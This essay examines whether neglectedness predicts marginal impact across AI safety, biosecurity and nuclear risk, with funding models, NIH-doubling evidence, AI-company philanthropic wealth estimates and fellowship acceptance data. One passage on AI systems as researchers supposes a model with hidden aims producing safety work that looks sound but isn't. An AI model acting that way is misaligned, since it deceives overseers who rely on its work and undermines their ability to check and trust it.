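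In one of Rethink Priorities' worked examples, a donor with $10 million wants to do the most good on average. The biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and the nuclear fund 1.11 × 10³¹, a difference of about 1%. If the donor distrusts the most optimistic simulations, both scores become negative, and Sentinel Bio's falls to −5.18 × 10²⁹. The ranking of these funds against global health therefore depends heavily on a few extremely good outcomes.

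The near tie suggests that a smaller nuclear risk can deserve as much of a donor's attention as a larger biological one. But the researchers had to assume how extinction risk divides between AI, biology and nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in that division can shift large parts of the budget. For the same reason, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the split between these funds than in its other recommendations. A donor who disagrees with the assumed risks has little reason to accept the tie.

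## Is neglectedness a reliable sign that extra work will do more good?

Neglectedness is a reliable sign that extra work will do more good only when a field is small for reasons unrelated to how much good the work does. For example, nuclear policy's small budget is a reason to join the field if donors avoid it because it went out of fashion, but a reason to stay away if they have looked hard and found no way to influence it, even though returns can diminish in both cases.

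### What other funders know

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* compares two extreme cases. In the first, other funders choose causes at random. Crowded causes are then no better on average than neglected ones, so with diminishing returns, an extra dollar does more good on average in a neglected cause. In the second, all other funders are well informed, share a new funder's values, and put each dollar where it does the most good. The last dollar then does equal good in every cause they support, so the new funder can't use budget size to choose between those causes.

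With the invented fields A and B, the best split puts 978 people in A and 122 in B. B is eight times as neglected, yet a newcomer would add about 0.4 units in either. If there were also a problem C, where even the first person would add only 0.1 units, nobody would work on it, so the most neglected problem would also be the worst one to join.

Real funders fall somewhere between the two extremes. A defender of the heuristic can reply that people should use it only to compare causes that are equally important and tractable. That works if other funders know no more than the person choosing, but a bigger budget may also reflect something they know and the newcomer doesn't. The post writes the marginal value of a cause as

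(v + u) ÷ r

where r is the money the cause already gets, v is the importance and tractability that an outsider can see, and u is the part the outsider can't see. Suppose two causes both have a v of 10, and one gets $10 million while the other gets $1 million. If u is zero for both, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller cause. But if u is 8 for the larger cause and −8 for the smaller one, the values are 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 and 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so the smaller cause is only 11% better.

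How much of the advantage survives depends on how closely budgets follow hidden value. Suppose funders set budgets in proportion to what each cause is really worth, but fashion, history and luck then multiply or divide those budgets. Let q be the share of the variation in budgets, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from real differences an outsider can't see. If two causes look equally good, one gets R times the resources of the other and returns are logarithmic, then the next dollar on average does

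R^(1−q)

times as much good in the smaller one. The table applies this to AI safety's lead in resources, leaving aside its higher stakes.

| Smaller field, and what the comparison counts | Advantage if q = 0 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, people | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Biosecurity, philanthropy | 9–23 | 3–4.8 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Nuclear security, philanthropy | 37–62 | 6.1–7.9 | 2.1–2.3 |

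If q is 0.5, Cotra's midpoints would put AI safety ahead of biosecurity by a factor of 4.8 instead of 1.8. Nobody has measured q, but the reasons funders entered or left these fields give some idea of its value.

Some funders left the nuclear field for reasons that had little to do with how much good another grant would do. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) evaluated a programme that began in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014. The Hewlett Foundation had always meant the programme to be temporary, and security had never been central to the foundation's work.

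The MacArthur Foundation's exit is better evidence of low value, but not very good evidence. Its *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* explains that the foundation saw no way to reach its ambitious goals in time, but those goals concerned only one part of nuclear policy. The foundation had also been unlucky in its timing, as the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. In addition, the foundation's new president was reviewing its programmes.

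Coefficient Giving has roughly the same values as the people in this debate, so its choice to mostly stay out of nuclear risk after examining the field is harder to dismiss. When Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, asked why effective altruists don't give nuclear risk a higher priority, David Manheim replied that the foundation had investigated it early on and decided to keep it a small focus.

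But other informed donors have become more involved. Manheim added that Longview gave the subject more attention as other funders withdrew. Founders Pledge helped to found the nuclear donors' consortium in 2025. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) gives a reason for neglect other than low value: most promising nuclear projects need more money than a single funder can provide. Because informed donors have both left and entered the field, the nuclear budget is some evidence about value, but a q near 1 would be hard to believe.

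When funding falls, a field can also lose its least useful work first. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* reports Toma's view that some nuclear groups had for years survived only because of philanthropy, and that a big funder's exit can be healthy if it makes ineffective groups close. To the extent that this happened, MacArthur's exit created fewer good funding opportunities than the fall in funding suggests. The same document also describes the exit as an opportunity, because a donor who replaces much of the lost money gains a lot of influence over the field's direction.

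The selection objection is stronger for biosecurity, because Coefficient Giving funds both biosecurity and AI safety and employs specialists in each. If the foundation had balanced the two perfectly, biosecurity's smaller budget would be no reason to prefer it. But it probably hasn't, since its AI safety grants roughly tripled in a year, which suggests that the balance is still changing. Abbey, who works there, thinks biosecurity is neglected on the margin. Headcounts may also be a weaker sign than budgets of what funders know today, since people take years to train and change careers.

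### Looking for a difference in values

A person can partly avoid the selection problem by looking for causes that others neglect because they have different values. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the size of this difference in values is a better guide than a cause's budget because it doesn't depend on what other funders know about the cause's tractability.

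In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano worked out how much more value people should get from working on things they care about more than society does. Suppose society would give up ten units of some good X for one basket of other goods. If society spends its money sensibly, the ten units and the basket cost the same to produce. Someone who thinks a single unit of X is worth the whole basket then gets ten times as much value by paying for X. More generally, a person who cares about something K times as much as society does should expect about K times the return from working on it. Christiano's example was animal suffering, which most people don't weigh heavily.

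The rule applies only to projects that society almost thinks worth funding, because a project that nobody else would consider may simply be bad. K also has to compare the person with the least enthusiastic donor who still supports the cause, rather than with the average citizen. Animal charities get their money from people who already care about animals, so K is smaller than a survey of the public would suggest.

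For someone who gives great weight to future generations, K is large for any work that prevents extinction, because governments and voters mostly care about people alive now. That is a good reason to expect both AI safety and catastrophic biosecurity to get too little money, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to the other, since the main donors to both already care about future generations. K is probably lower for preventing nuclear war, because a nuclear war would kill voters as well as their descendants.

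### Judging projects directly

Some critics would drop the neglectedness heuristic and evaluate the next project directly. Anyone who can estimate what a grant will achieve doesn't need to know how big the field is. For example, Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each, and he didn't need to know how much was already being spent on asteroids.

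Crowded fields can also contain excellent projects, because people often spend money badly. One critic went through a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Coefficient Giving was still able to fund protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize. Some of the money in a crowded field also cancels out. For example, some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it, but a total for climate spending counts both.

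Someone who dismisses a problem because it isn't neglected will miss chances to improve on poor existing work. An entrepreneur looking at a heavily funded industry would ask whether the existing companies were any good before ruling it out.

The main reply is that nobody has time to inspect every cause. A quick look at who already works on a problem can help someone decide which ten causes out of a hundred to study properly. A comment on Saulius Šimčikas's *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) recommends using the informal version of the three factors to rule causes out and the formal version to compare them numerically. Even as a filter, neglectedness works better on narrow areas than on broad ones, since a search that ruled out all of science as not neglected would never have reached protein design.

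Inspecting particular opportunities is also least useful when they are furthest in the future. 80,000 Hours points out that people invest in resources they will use only later, and that predicting particular opportunities may be harder than reasoning about neglectedness. A student who starts a biology degree in 2026 can't examine the projects that will need staff in 2032, but can reasonably guess which fields will still be short of people.

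Once a researcher has estimated a project's value directly, the weight that neglectedness still deserves depends on how accurate that estimate is. Suppose the direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, while an estimate based on the size of the field is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the best average on a logarithmic scale gives the direct estimate 92% of the weight. If both are typically wrong by a factor of ten, they deserve equal weight. An estimate of how many malaria deaths a shipment of nets will prevent may be close to the first case, but estimates of how far a policy paper lowers the risk of extinction are much closer to the second.

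Direct inspection of a project must also take other people's work into account. Suppose a donor considers paying for opinion polls on AI safety when several think tanks already plan to run them and have funders ready. The polls may be important and easy to do, but the donor's money would change very little. The donor needs to know who else would do this particular project, and the total size of the field is only a rough guide to that.

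### Differences in tractability

Neglectedness is also misleading when the neglected problem is much harder. But neglectedness probably varies more across problems than tractability does. 80,000 Hours scores problems on scales that cover six orders of magnitude for neglectedness and four for tractability. Thomas Kwa thinks even four is too many, and argued in 2022 that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

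Kwa's argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, that the problem can be solved in principle, and that somebody has a plan for solving it. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He didn't consider them important problems, because nobody had any idea how to attack them, and that was a good reason to neglect them.

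Even if Kwa is right, a hundredfold range in tractability is wide enough to reverse a comparison between existential risks, because AI safety's lead in resources is smaller than that. His argument is a good reason to doubt that one cause is a thousand times as tractable as another, but it can't rule out that AI safety is ten times as tractable as nuclear policy.

In his reply to Rockwell, Jackson Wagner, who isn't a nuclear specialist, gave reasons to suspect such a difference. Presidents, generals and officials in a few countries make most of the decisions about nuclear weapons. Effective altruists have little influence over these people in Washington, and less in Moscow or Beijing. Many of the people who build advanced AI live near San Francisco and go to some of the same social events as people who worry about it. Wagner put biosecurity between nuclear weapons and AI, because it is partly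 an academic field that outsiders can influence through papers, conferences and campaigns for regulation.

It is also unclear which nuclear policies would help. Smaller arsenals should make the worst possible war less destructive. But if the United States gave up its land-based missiles, an enemy might attack other targets instead of remote missile silos, which could cause more damage. Manheim added that experts broadly agree little can be done except at the margin.

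These doubts could decide the comparison. If nuclear work is a tenth as tractable as AI safety, nuclear risk would have to be 4–7%, rather than 0.4–0.7%, for a donor's next dollar to do equal good in the two fields, even if no government money counts, and few people would defend a figure that high.

But some nuclear security work avoids these obstacles. In the same discussion, an employee of Founders Pledge disputed the gloomy view, saying that plenty of good nuclear projects were short of money. According to Founders Pledge, unofficial talks involving the United States get only $1–4 million a year from philanthropy. Such talks can be useful without a treaty. David Denkenberger, who works on nuclear risk, argued that preparing to feed people when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun is more neglected than AI safety, and that simulations show it to be competitive in cost-effectiveness.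 This preparation doesn't require agreement between nuclear powers either. The difficulty of disarmament is therefore not a good estimate of the difficulty of all nuclear work.

*Neglectedness is not enough* is more pessimistic about international conflict in general. It argues that governments would benefit from progress and universities would reward it, so if the subject is still neglected, it is probably intractable. This inference is hasty, because a country that pays for a safer world gets only part of the benefit and may prefer to let others pay. Governments can therefore spend too little on preventing war even when more spending would work.

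### Neglected work within AI safety

Crowding in one kind of AI work doesn't mean people should leave AI. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that effective altruists should look for neglected solutions as well as neglected problems, although there are more solutions than problems, and they are harder to list.

William MacAskill named several neglected areas in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, including what character AI systems should have, how AI could spread persuasive falsehoods, what rights AI systems should have, and who should govern space. He thought additional people would generally do more good in such areas than in technical AI safety or related governance. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

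MacAskill's explanation for the neglect partly answers the selection objection. Some companies offer new safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, and the work is prestigious. A public campaigner earns far less and gets more abuse. These incentives draw people into technical research whether or not they can do the most good there. But he accepted that his case may look weak to people who think an AI takeover is very likely. He also warned that the new areas had few organisations or fellowships, so most people interested in them should do something else for a while and be ready to move later.

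Advocacy is a more conventional example of work that may be neglected. Michael Dickens, in a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, argued that research on AI safety lowers the risk only if companies and governments act on it. He cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three times as many people do research on AI governance as advocate for policies. Quick estimates in the review put funding for advocacy and other practical policy work below 10% of funding for research.

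McAleese counted 500 non-technical AI safety staff. If a quarter of them were advocates, there would be 125, fewer than the 160 people in catastrophic biosecurity. On a rough calculation that uses Cotra's midpoints and assumes logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next advocate would do as much good as the next person in biosecurity if advocacy could address only about 6% of the risk from AI. Advocacy is therefore a serious alternative to changing fields for someone who thinks technical research is overcrowded.

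The inputs are poor, though. Dickens had no background in policy, spent three months on the review and did not seriously try to measure how much money went into each kind of work. Election spending on AI safety has also grown since then. Advocacy can also do harm. Dickens believes much past advocacy backfired because people who heard how important AI would be decided to build it. He was still optimistic, partly because SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had passed the legislature and failed only when the governor vetoed it.

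Biosecurity and nuclear security have neglected corners too, such as work on mirror life, so a fair comparison has to divide all three fields.

Dividing a field too finely can also make neglectedness misleading. A donor could define a cause as helping one poor person whom nobody else helps. The cause would be completely neglected, but helping that person would do no more good than helping someone else just as poor. A narrow area deserves extra attention only if it contains good work that people in the wider field have overlooked.

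### Knowing why a field is neglected

Neglectedness is most useful when someone can identify its cause. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that the heuristic works only if something other than low importance or low tractability explains the neglect. Sudden changes in funding are often easier to explain than long-standing differences between fields. For example, a donor who replaced the nuclear funding that Longview lost when FTX collapsed could be fairly confident that nobody had dropped the projects because they were weak.

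The same explanation fits some of the growth in AI safety. MacAskill expected rising valuations of AI companies to give hundreds of people large sums to donate, totaling billions of dollars. If AI safety gets more money because its supporters are richer, not because anyone has found better projects, the next dollar probably does less good than before. A recent influx of this kind is therefore better evidence for moving money elsewhere than a long-standing gap between two fields' budgets. But part of the growth is a response to faster AI progress, which may have made AI safety work more urgent.

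The kind of work needed also depends on why a problem is neglected. When people ignore a danger because they reason badly about small probabilities, they may start paying attention once the danger becomes easier to see, as happened with AI. A short campaign that brings such a problem to governments' attention could achieve more than years of work by a few specialists. Better evidence is less likely to change people's minds when they ignore a problem because they don't care much about those it affects. Engineered pandemics are neglected partly for both reasons. Governments may spend more on preventing them as the threat becomes clearer, but they will probably still undervalue the future generations who would benefit most.

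## What happens when money reaches a research field faster than people?

When money reaches a research field faster than trained people do, employers bid against each other for staff, funders accept weaker projects, or the money goes unspent. An additional dollar then does less good than it would have if the field had grown to the same size slowly. AI safety may soon receive far more money than it does now, from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies.

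### Why speed matters

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe a research workforce with the equation

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

where K(t) is the number of researchers in year t, I(t) is the number of newly trained people who join that year, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 10% leave each year, so it needs 100 newcomers to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 within a year it needs 1,100 newcomers, and after that only 200 a year. Anyone who started training during the rush then finds far fewer openings. If the growth takes five years instead, the field needs 300 to 380 newcomers a year before the number settles at 200.

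Fast growth also costs more per person. New staff need experienced people to supervise them, and building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. If the cost of disruption rises with the square of the number hired in a year, as economists often assume, that cost is five times as high for hiring 500 people in one year as for hiring 100 a year for five years. But people hired in the fifth year do four years less work than those hired in the first, so someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may prefer to hire quickly despite the extra cost.

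### The NIH doubling

The best-known funding surge was at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic research in biology. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress then held the budget roughly flat, and by 2007 inflation had cut its value by 7–11%, depending on the price index.

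While the NIH budget doubled, laboratories hired many more postdocs, the junior scientists who do much of the hands-on work, but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for NIH's main research grant.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
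| Applications from potential first-time winners | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

Applications kept rising after the money stopped, because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied again and again.

Research output did not clearly jump. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year kept growing at about the same rate as before. Freeman and Van Reenen concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, so their evidence only suggests that slower funding growth would have achieved more.

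Lerchenmueller (2018) studied 14,547 scientists in *Does more money lead to more innovation?* He matched those who won their first main NIH grant before the NIH budget doubled, or towards the end of the doubling, with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Relative to their matches, the later winners published 14% fewer papers over the next five years than the earlier winners did, and their papers got 16% fewer citations and were 9% less novel. The decline was largest among the best scientists, who seemed to choose safer projects when money was easier to get.

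That working paper probably overstates the harm from rapid growth. Scientists who won grants near the end of the doubling spent much of the next five years in the freeze. Also, when money is plentiful, scientists who miss one grant can find another more easily, which narrows the gap between winners and their matches even if nobody does worse work.

The evidence is also mixed on whether extra money goes to weaker projects. In 2009 an economic stimulus package unexpectedly gave NIH more to spend. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that projects funded from the regular budget were better on average than those funded by the stimulus, judging by the number and impact of their papers. But Gowder reports on a study of NIH awards to small businesses in which 19 stimulus-funded projects did about as well as 479 regular ones. The stimulus sample is small, but the result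 suggests that the next proposals on a funder's list are sometimes nearly as good as the last ones it accepted.

The NIH case applies only partly to AI safety. NIH was so large that its growth depended on training new biologists or bringing them from abroad, while AI safety can recruit from a much larger machine-learning industry. Private donors can also save money for later years. But NIH's budget grew by only about 12% a year in real terms, while AI safety commitments grew by more than 200% in one year. AI safety also had a small bust when FTX's Future Fund collapsed after some people had left their jobs to start new projects.

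### Pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of trained scientists changes slowly. As a result, a significant fraction of extra government research money becomes higher pay, as Goolsbee (1998) showed using American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* He concluded that estimates ignoring this may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30–50%. A programme credited with $100 of benefits would then have produced $67–77.

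Postrel (1999) reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that between 1968 and 1994, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the military needed, but not for civil or chemical engineers. Companies without government contracts also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research of their own.

AI safety employs too few machine-learning researchers to affect their pay in general, so Goolsbee's percentages probably don't apply to it. It can hire more at the going rate, but that rate is high. Most senior researchers at AI companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million, according to The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates much more spending on AI policy. Goolsbee's result applies much better to people who have already led a safety team or judged grants in the field. There are few of them, and training more takes over a year, so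 extra money will mostly raise their pay or move them from one group to another.

### Ideas

A field can also run short of good ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Companies now need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace. This is a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes the paper's finding that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years.

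This is good evidence that returns diminish over decades, but it tells us little about sudden growth, because the number of chip researchers rose gradually. If productivity falls by 6.8% a year, it drops by about 30% in five years, which is a small change compared with grants tripling in one year. Ideas in AI safety may also get easier to find for a while, since researchers can study new behaviour in each new generation of models.

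Research funding can still earn high returns when research productivity is falling. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied changes in the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140–210% on non-defence research. But according to Clancy's account of their work in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, a 1% rise in the government's stock of research tends to raise national productivity by 0.2% between 8 and 15 years later. That delay weakens the case against the NIH doubling, because Freeman and Van Reenen judged it within a few years. The delay is also a problem for AI safety if dangerous systems arrive sooner, although a safety technique can spread through a few AI companies much faster than a discovery spreads through an economy.

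### The expected fortunes

The largest expected source of new money is wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) estimated that people and foundations connected with the two companies held about $370 billion for charity. The last column of the table differs only in using Anthropic's value when it listed in November, $1.5 trillion.

| Source | How Ransohoff calculated it | Her estimate | At Anthropic's listing price |
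|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | $90 billion | $155 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate, raised for the higher valuation | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion | $475 billion |
| Yearly giving at 10% | | $37 billion | About $48 billion |

Her upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors give away 15% a year. The new column slightly overstates the founders' share, because new shares created in the listing diluted their stake.

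Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which values the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic announced that buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of these, worth about $2 billion, and the company received the rest of the money. So the founders and staff now own shares with a public price, but few of them have cash from the listing. Insiders usually must wait some months to sell.

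The price could also fall. Collins (2026) reports in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* that the company expected to lose more than $80 billion this year. The OpenAI Foundation's share depends on OpenAI, which was still only planning to list when TNW wrote about Coefficient Giving's forecast. If both companies lost half their value, the yearly total would also halve.

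The payout rate is just as uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that rich people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4–6 billion a year. The rate is probably higher for money that already belongs to a charity, since American private foundations must pay out 5% a year. At 5%, the OpenAI Foundation alone would pay out $11 billion. Many Anthropic staff may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and have no deadline for passing the money on. Fortune (2026) puts the total in these funds at over $300 billion. About a quarter leaves them each year, and much of that only moves to another donor-advised fund.

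In the same discussion, Berger of Coefficient Giving called Ransohoff's figures reasonable to within an order of magnitude. Reich also said they might be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save.

### How much AI safety could use

Only part of this money would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of the OpenAI Foundation's and the Anthropic founders' wealth will become cash, how much of that cash they will give away, and what share will go to AI safety. In the main scenario, their giving to AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays about level. Chuzeville thinks the field could use only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028. In this scenario, the field's capacity to use money catches up in 2033, after about $20 billion has piled up, and by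 2035 it is more than twice the available money.

Chuzeville presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and its starting point looks too low. He puts AI safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, while Manifund's list of the main funders adds up to $0.57 billion. AI safety groups will probably spend about $1.2 billion in 2026, more than the $0.92 billion they could use well in 2028 under his model. Either they are already wasting some of the money, or his estimate of capacity is too low. If the $0.92 billion limit were right, there would be no room for new donors in 2028, because Coefficient Giving alone is committing over $1 billion a year.

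The next table changes one assumption at a time. Unless otherwise noted, capacity grows by 50% a year after 2028, which roughly reproduces Chuzeville's dates.

| Assumption | New money per year ($ billion) | Usable in 2028 ($ billion) | Capacity catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 6.84 | 0.92 | 2033 |
| Donors give AI safety half as much | 3.42 | 0.92 | 2032 |
| Founders give more, in line with Anthropic's listing price | 9.3 | 0.92 | 2034 |
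| 2025 baseline of $0.57 billion | 6.84 | 2.4 | 2031 |
| Capacity grows by 25% a year | 6.84 | 0.92 | 2037 |
| Capacity doubles every year | 6.84 | 0.92 | 2031 |

Halving the money brings the date forward by one year, while halving capacity growth delays it by four. The higher baseline also reduces the unused money from about $20 billion to about $9 billion. The result therefore depends much more on how fast AI safety groups can grow than on what Anthropic is worth. Capacity growth of 50% a year is optimistic, because McAleese's fitted trends imply workforce growth of about 25% a year. To reach 50%, spending per person would also have to rise by 20% a year, and part of that would just be higher pay.

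When a field's funding surges, an extra person can be as useful as before, or more so. Suppose a field's output is the square root of money times people. If money triples and the workforce stays the same, output rises by 73%, the next dollar adds 42% less output than before, and the next person adds 73% more. If the good done depends on the logarithm of output, the next dollar does a third as much good as before and the next person does the same amount. On either assumption, more money in AI safety is a reason for donors to look elsewhere but not for people working in the field to leave.

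### The case that AI safety still needs money

Coefficient Giving argued in a 2025 essay, *AI safety and security need more funders*, that outside donors could still do a great deal. It estimated that the projects it recommended to them were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it made for its main donor. There could still be a glut of money elsewhere in the field, because some of those projects, such as lobbying, are hard for a large foundation to support. The essay also predates the growth of 2026.

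Julian Hazell's experience at Coefficient Giving is more direct evidence about capacity. The Counterfactual quotes him as saying that his team had tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had been short of people to assess grants rather than good projects to fund. But the team was judging its own grants before most of the results were in. It was also giving about $140 million a year, a fiftieth of the sum in Chuzeville's scenario.

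The Counterfactual accepts that research can't absorb billions of dollars, but argues that media and politics can do so immediately, because the film studios, advertisers and campaign staff already exist. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, for example, cost $1.1 billion. Spending the money well is harder. The same post admits that a well-reviewed documentary about AI earned only $713,480 in American cinemas.

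Its own figures for political spending also suggest that billions would be far more than AI safety needs. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a political fund linked to OpenAI has $125 million, and Meta is spending $65 million on state elections. Matching all three would cost $295 million, about 4% of $6.84 billion. Political work could absorb much more money than it gets now, but beyond some point opponents would probably respond by spending more.

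### AI systems as researchers

So far, these estimates treat capacity as a matter of finding people. AI systems now do a growing share of research work, and a funder can rent more of them in an afternoon. If they can do a share *a* of the work in a field, and scarce people must do the rest, the field's capacity can rise by at most a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

That is a factor of two if AI does half the work and five if it does 80%. In Chuzeville's main scenario, using all $6.84 billion in 2028 would require AI to do about 87% of the work, or 65% with the higher 2025 baseline. Those shares are plausible for running experiments and writing code, but less so for deciding which experiments matter or persuading a government to act on the results.

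Checking may be the hardest part of safety research to hand over to AI. A model with hidden aims could produce work that looks sound but isn't, so people would have to review it or find reliable ways to automate the review. If the field spent billions on computing without solving this problem, its spending would grow more than its capacity for sound research. AI companies can also buy the same AI labour to develop more powerful models, so AI safety could do far more research and still fall behind.

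Cheap AI labour would also change which people the field needs. In the returns formula, work by AI systems counts towards a field's resources, like human work. If AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, one more person who does what the systems can do adds very little. Someone who can direct and check the systems may be worth more than before, because each hour of their time lets more AI work go ahead.

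AI research could also help biosecurity and nuclear policy, but probably less evenly. AI systems can design a respirator or search for signs of an engineered virus, but they can't do much to speed up a factory or replace a former official whom the US and Chinese governments both trust.

### What the money could do elsewhere

The new fortunes could also end the neglect of other fields. One per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion is $370 million a year, more than donors now give to nuclear security and catastrophic biosecurity together. If new donors cared even slightly about those risks, most of the gap in philanthropic funding could close within a few years, and the argument for moving money out of AI safety would be much weaker.

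Charity as a whole should have little trouble with such sums. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* notes that American giving grew by $30 billion last year. The Center for Global Development, a think tank on global poverty, argues in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively, on things like new vaccines for the world's poorest people. Its examples of proven programmes include bed nets and treatment for severely malnourished children. Health workers already know how to deliver both, so these programmes can grow faster than a young research field.

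Nuclear security and biosecurity fall in between. Nuclear groups could probably use about $60 million soon, for promising proposals that the donors' consortium couldn't afford. Snyder-Beattie's respirator stockpile could use several times as much money with very few staff. Other biosecurity work would face the same shortage of people as AI safety, with a much smaller workforce to grow from.

New donors may not spread their money so widely. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety in particular, and he expects less than half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. If most of it goes to AI, the other fields could lose staff as well as miss out on funding. Specialists in treaties or pathogens would probably gain little from this spending, as chemical engineers did from military spending, because few AI safety employers want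 to hire them. But good managers, writers and policy analysts can work in any of these fields, so a biosecurity group that wants to keep them will have to match AI safety salaries.

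## Are there too many junior applicants in AI safety and too few people elsewhere?

AI safety has far more junior applicants than openings, but there are few jobs for them in biosecurity or nuclear risk. AI safety and biosecurity are both short of experienced people who can supervise others or run projects. Nuclear non-profits mainly lack money for salaries. Governments have nuclear vacancies, but most of those jobs involve building, maintaining or guarding weapons.

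### Getting into a fellowship

Researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a few months of work under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the best-known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. These figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
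| Passed a basic screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one research team | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one research team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate has since risen to 5.7%, but entry hasn't necessarily become easier, because the two figures may count applicants differently. Among applicants who completed every stage, the summer 2025 rate was about 7%.

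### What a low acceptance rate shows

A low acceptance rate shows that places are scarce compared with applications, but not how many of the rejected applicants could have done good work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who chose the wrong track, and long shots. Of these, only the near misses are ready for the work and are rejected because there are too few places.

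MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that the number of places limits offers but not rankings, so applicants who were ranked but got no offer give a rough count of near misses. Research teams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. By this measure, MATS left out one suitable person for every two it offered a place. That surplus is real, but it is only 3% of the 2,077 people who got no offer.

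The number of near misses is probably higher, because the selection is noisy. MATS dropped 1,187 people before the last stage, mostly because of scores a language model gave their applications. For three earlier cohorts, MATS (2026) compared application data with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do. However, these results cover only admitted applicants, so they can't show that the screening fails to separate strong applicants from weak ones.

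Acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people fail, since the same person can apply many times. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten programmes with 50 places each, and nobody takes two places. Every programme accepts 5% of its applicants, yet half of the people get in somewhere. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Research teams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow describes winning a place for autumn 2026 after rejections from two other fellowships, and from eight of the nine MATS teams on the same application.

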